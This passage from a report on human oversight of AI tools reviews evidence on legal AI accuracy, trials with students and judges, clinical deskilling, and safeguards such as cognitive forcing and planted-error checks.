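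AI can also help check citations, though it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All five models struggled with subtler errors.

### How often models guess

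When a legal research tool finds no good source, its response depends partly on the language model it uses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

This rate matters in practice because a lawyer who gets a confident wrong answer may stop looking, while one who gets no answer will continue. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one that guessed wrong on half of the rest would give 20 wrong answers, and one that guessed wrong on 5% would give two.

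A low guessing rate alone is not enough. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. The test covers general knowledge, not legal research with a database, so rates in a legal tool could be quite different.

### Trials with law students

Accuracy tests measure only the software, so researchers have run randomised trials, mostly with students, to measure how it affects users' work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

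Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first released in 2025, tested two newer systems: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool from vLex. The 127 students each did six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. Each student did two assignments without AI and two with each system, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine.

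| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Invented or false material, all assignments | 11 instances | 3 instances |

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that students' work became clearer and better organised with both systems, and that o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either system made the work more accurate was mixed.

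The students produced four instances of false material without AI and three with vLex's tool, according to the company's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). A difference of one, with about 254 assignments in each condition, is no evidence that the tool hallucinates less than people, although vLex advertised it as such. Even the difference between eleven instances with o1-preview and four without AI is uncertain. If both conditions were equally prone to such errors, chance would still produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time.

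Schwarcz and colleagues received money from two law firms and their own universities. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

### Evidence from judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial with working professionals, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a retrieval-based assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and, instead of that training, a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

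Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Courts where more judges had both the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases. At the typical level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. The share of decisions appealed fell slightly.

The fall in appeals is reassuring but weak evidence that the decisions were sound. People may accept a wrong decision because they can't afford to appeal or because the reasoning looks convincing, and AI could make bad reasoning look better. The researchers did not plant errors to see whether judges caught them, so the trial does not measure automation bias.

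Some related evidence comes from an older technology, the computer-generated scores that show some US judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on these scores, found that they have at most a modest effect on judges' decisions, and it found no evidence that judges over-rely on them. These findings may not apply to legal research tools, because a judge can form a view of a defendant independently of the score, while a lawyer who asks for the law on an unfamiliar subject has no view to compare with the answer.

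### What has changed for junior lawyers

Junior lawyers have adopted AI quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports that in a LexisNexis survey in Britain, 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI to do their work. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, and the respondents may have meant only that they would hate to work without them.

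These surveys contain little information about which tasks lawyers have handed over to AI, but other evidence suggests that lawyers mostly use it for preliminary work. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* used it to start their research and to find the right terms for further searches, which they then did themselves. The judges in Pakistan mainly used it to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting.

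Junior lawyers traditionally do the first pass, so many people expect firms to hire fewer juniors. The trials did not test this prediction. Suppose junior lawyers spend 40% of their time on research and drafting, and AI cuts that time by a quarter. A firm would then need 10% fewer junior hours for the same work. It could hire nine juniors instead of ten, but it could also take on more cases or lower its prices.

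Concern about training also rests partly on argument. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (2026) argues that lawyers become experts by drafting, coming across related cases while searching, and learning how sure to be when the law is unclear. If AI does this work, juniors may never acquire the judgment that the profession's rules assume a supervising lawyer has. Bainbridge made the same point about the second generation of operators, who never did the job by hand.

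Some law schools are already acting on the concern. Hicks notes that Berkeley's law school bars AI for most coursework. The University of Texas law school changed its AI policy in 2026 to prevent skill loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026).

### Whether early use of AI weakens understanding

Four professors at the University of Minnesota, including Schwarcz, tested this directly in 2026 with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four stages:

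1. Students had up to 75 minutes to summarise an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions on the rule, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's problem. They could consult their own summary but not AI.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise that second memo in 20 minutes.

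The students who used AI in the first stage wrote summaries that were 50–70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The researchers had expected these students to understand the rule less well afterwards, but found no sign of that. The students who had used AI also did better in the third stage, when nobody had it.

Schwarcz told Law360, in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that students could consult their summaries in the third stage, and those who had used AI had better summaries. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and their results support the more modest conclusion that using AI once did no harm.

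In the last stage, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones tended to get worse. The strong memos may have got worse because students accepted poor suggestions from Gemini, which would be automation bias. But some memos get a high first mark partly by luck, and these would tend to score lower the second time however students revised them. The trial had no group that revised without AI, which would have separated the two explanations.

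By contrast, a Cornell study found that students who used AI on one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner, Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko told Bloomberg Law. Nyarko called the evidence on lost skills "complicated". Both results concern short-term effects, so neither shows what happens to someone who uses AI every day for the first five years of a career.

A junior lawyer can confirm that a case the tool cites exists and, given time, find out whether it supports the point. But noticing what the tool has missed takes knowledge of the field, which lawyers have traditionally gained by doing research. Midwest Frontier AI advises that people reviewing AI output should not be learning something new from it, because they may be too easily persuaded. That is good advice for an expert, but almost everything is new to a junior lawyer. Firms that follow it would have to give the checking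 to senior lawyers, whose time costs more, and the juniors would still need another way to learn.

### Who may give legal advice

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law require a lawyer to be involved. Each US state defines the practice of law and forbids people without a licence to do it. Broadly, anyone may publish general legal information, but only a lawyer may advise other people on how the law applies to their situation. For example, a website can explain how evictions work, but a company that tells a particular tenant which defence to use may be practising law.

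Chatbots blur this line because they answer whatever question a person asks. People may represent themselves in court, so a tenant can lawfully use a chatbot to prepare a defence. The legal risk falls mainly on the company that supplies the advice, as in the insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI. The risk is probably greatest for products sold as a replacement for a lawyer.

US states can quickly change the rules on what legal help software may provide. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. Within months, the state legislature changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The restriction is narrower in England and Wales, where only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, are reserved for authorised people, and anyone may give ordinary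 legal advice.

The American rules require human oversight of legal advice. A law firm may use AI for nearly all of its research and drafting, but it can't sell the same service without a lawyer. This gives clients someone answerable for mistakes, though it also protects lawyers from competition.

The rules apply however good the advice is, so they can keep useful help from people who can't afford a lawyer. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 current models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems, such as debt or eviction. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing users to local services, where they met only 30–50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A state could reasonably let the software explain the law and require it to refer people to a legal aid office, but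 that would help only if the referrals became much more reliable.

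## Which safeguards against over-reliance and skill loss have been tested

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from medicine and online experiments, so it needs care when applied to piloting or legal research.

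### Where people and AI gained by working together

People using an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were the more accurate of the two. In one experiment, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone scored 55%, and people using the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

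In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, hurricane forecasters should add more to intensity forecasts, where they match or beat Google DeepMind's model, than to track forecasts, where the model is usually more accurate.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. Average scores also barely reflect rare disasters, which are often the reason for keeping a person involved.

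Newer models have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyzed 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

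In the newer data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This somewhat supports Maastricht's plan to give software the routine flights instead of having a controller approve every decision. But the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Combining human and AI judgments can also improve accuracy when the two make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because their errors partly cancelled out. The weather service's hybrid ensemble probably benefits for the same reason.

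### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the camera image. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

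The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference, but the workload had also risen, from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths, and doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

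Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying. Detection rates also fell the most at the clinics where they were highest at the start, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about the study.

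Two later studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The margin of error rules out a fall as steep as the Polish one, but not a smaller one.

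The other study followed doctors in Japan for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that their detection without AI did not decline, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the AI's developers were on the team. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, were less reassured, because the doctors had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suggested that AI draws attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 such cancers, averaging two centimetres across, and that differences between the patients were a likelier explanation.

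Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, which could reconcile the results. If AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may have kept their skill but slipped into a temporary habit of searching less actively. That habit would still be dangerous in a job where the machine is normally on and fails without warning.

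### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. People who have already committed to an answer notice when the machine's answer differs, and then have a reason to find out why.

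*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence figure. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

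| Correct picks | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, though people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice. On the questions the AI got right, people's scores work out to about 67% correct with forcing and 72% without.

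This trade-off becomes worse as the AI improves. If the same percentages held for an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, forcing would correct about two more errors per 1,000 questions but add about 50 new ones. Forcing would be worthwhile only if following the AI into an error did roughly 26 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That might be true in aviation, but probably not when a forecaster is rounding tomorrow's temperature.

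A randomised trial also found that doctors scored lower when they judged cases before seeing the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, those who judged first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but the AI-first group was clearly ahead on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored at least 87%, so the doctors had few bad answers to catch, which makes the trial weak evidence on whether judging first protects against them.

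Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their set-up. Doctors in the group that judged first pasted their answers into the AI, and this seemed to bias its analysis towards those answers, even though the analysis was meant to be independent. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to complete both before sharing either.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. How much people rely on AI may depend heavily on how sure they are of their first answer, though keeping that answer helps only if their confidence is justified. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident ones were less likely to switch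 to the AI's answer.

Forecasters are the best placed to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. They can write a forecast from observations and physics-based models before opening the AI guidance, and soon compare both with the actual weather. Lawyers can list the issues and leading cases they expect before they ask the AI a question, though a junior lawyer in an unfamiliar field may have little to list. Managers who receive recommendations from the FAA's SMART system could first record whether they expect a sector to overload.

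Controllers and pilots can make their own choice before asking the software only when the decision can wait, as when a pilot picks a diversion airport. An engine fire leaves no time for this, and people may need the protection most when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the AI influenced the experts' estimates more and the resulting errors were larger.

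### Showing confidence or reasons

Confidence figures are meant to help people decide when to check an AI's output, and explanations are meant to help them check it. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the newer meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but that result is also exploratory.

In five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch, which may explain the mixed results. When checking is no easier, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

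By that standard, an explanation should help a controller if it highlights the third aircraft that rules out a climb, because the controller can see that aircraft at a glance. A legal tool that opens a case at the quoted passage lets a lawyer check the quotation quickly, but explaining the cases it found won't reveal any it missed. A manager could check a stated reason for a SMART recommendation, such as low staffing, but not the traffic projection.

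Showing a model's confidence in its answers can also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimates about housing in which confidence figures brought people's trust in the model closer to the level that was warranted. The figures have to be accurate, though, and only forecasters can routinely test that, for example by checking that it rains on about 30 of the 100 days when an ensemble gives a 30% chance of rain. A lawyer seldom learns how many of a tool's "90% confident" answers were wrong.

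Another safeguard is to have the AI describe a problem without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, participants chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI.

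A warning that only describes a problem takes a controller extra time to act on, because the controller still has to work out an instruction. The conflict alert before the collision near Reagan National was a warning of this kind.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Inattention is part of the reason, but even a perfectly attentive reviewer would miss more of them, because a warning sign is less likely to indicate a real target when targets are rare.

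Suppose 80% of a machine's wrong answers look odd, and so do 10% of its right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, 450 look odd and 400 of those are wrong, so a reviewer who investigates an odd answer will usually find an error. If only ten of the 1,000 are wrong, 107 look odd and eight of those are wrong, so the reviewer will find no error in more than nine out of ten of the odd answers. Most people would then learn to let odd-looking answers pass, and would also stop searching sooner when nothing looks odd.

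Telling reviewers to be careful does little about this, because they repeatedly find that checking carefully makes no difference. Controllers who hear mostly nuisance alerts come to the same conclusion about checking alerts.

### Planting known errors

To make weapons a regular part of screeners' work, airports use software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Whether the screener flags the weapon or misses it, the screen then shows that it was a test. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

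Employers could plant false citations in the same way. A reviewer who checks 50 citations a day, of which one in 1,000 is false, would see a false one about once a month. Planting one a day would raise that to about 21 a month, and at five minutes each, checking the planted ones would take about an hour and 40 minutes a month. The planted citations would also measure the reviewer's miss rate, which the uncaught-error formula requires and employers seldom know. If the reviewer missed 24 of 240 planted citations in a year, the true miss rate would probably be between 6% and 14%.

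Airports' experience shows that planting errors is practical, but counting the weapons that screeners find can't show how well it works, because nobody counts the real ones they miss. A fair trial would plant errors for half the reviewers, then plant a different kind of error for all of them and compare how many each half caught. The second kind should differ because lawyers who practise on invented cases may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting real cases that the software has misdescribed.

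Law is the most promising of the four occupations for planting deliberate errors, because a draft usually waits for hours or days before anyone files it. The software would have to remove every planted citation before filing, since otherwise the firm would be giving the court a citation it had deliberately falsified. SMART's operators could plant a poor reroute among the recommendations and block it if a manager accepted it. For forecasters, planting an error in a practice forecast would be safer than planting one in guidance they are using to warn the public.

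Nobody should plant false conflicts or instrument failures in live traffic, because a controller who spent ten seconds on a fake conflict could miss a real one. These tests belong in simulators, provided the planted errors are infrequent and mixed into long, ordinary sessions.

### Practice without the machine

Regular work without the machine should keep a skill in use. Among airline pilots, recent hand-flying predicted skill better than long experience did. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach for doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. They propose scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it, but they did not test the idea.

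The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI prevents skill loss. Its doctors did 47% of their later procedures without AI, far more practice than any airline or law firm is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the drop, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, since nobody told the doctors which growths they had missed when working without AI. The study is no evidence against scheduled practice if workload caused the drop.

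Switching off a useful AI tool can also mean worse care for patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of procedures with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If they worked without AI one day in five, they would find a polyp in about 15 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so their patients would lose little if it were switched off. Practice without AI would therefore do the most harm to patients of the less experienced doctors, who most need to build the skill.

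Practising on past or simulated cases avoids that drawback. Forecasters can do this most cheaply because they can use archived data, while controllers and pilots need simulators and time away from work. A junior lawyer can research a question without AI and then compare the result with the tool's answer. This comparison also provides the feedback that the Polish doctors lacked. The firm would probably have to pay for those hours itself, because few clients will pay for research that software could have done in minutes.
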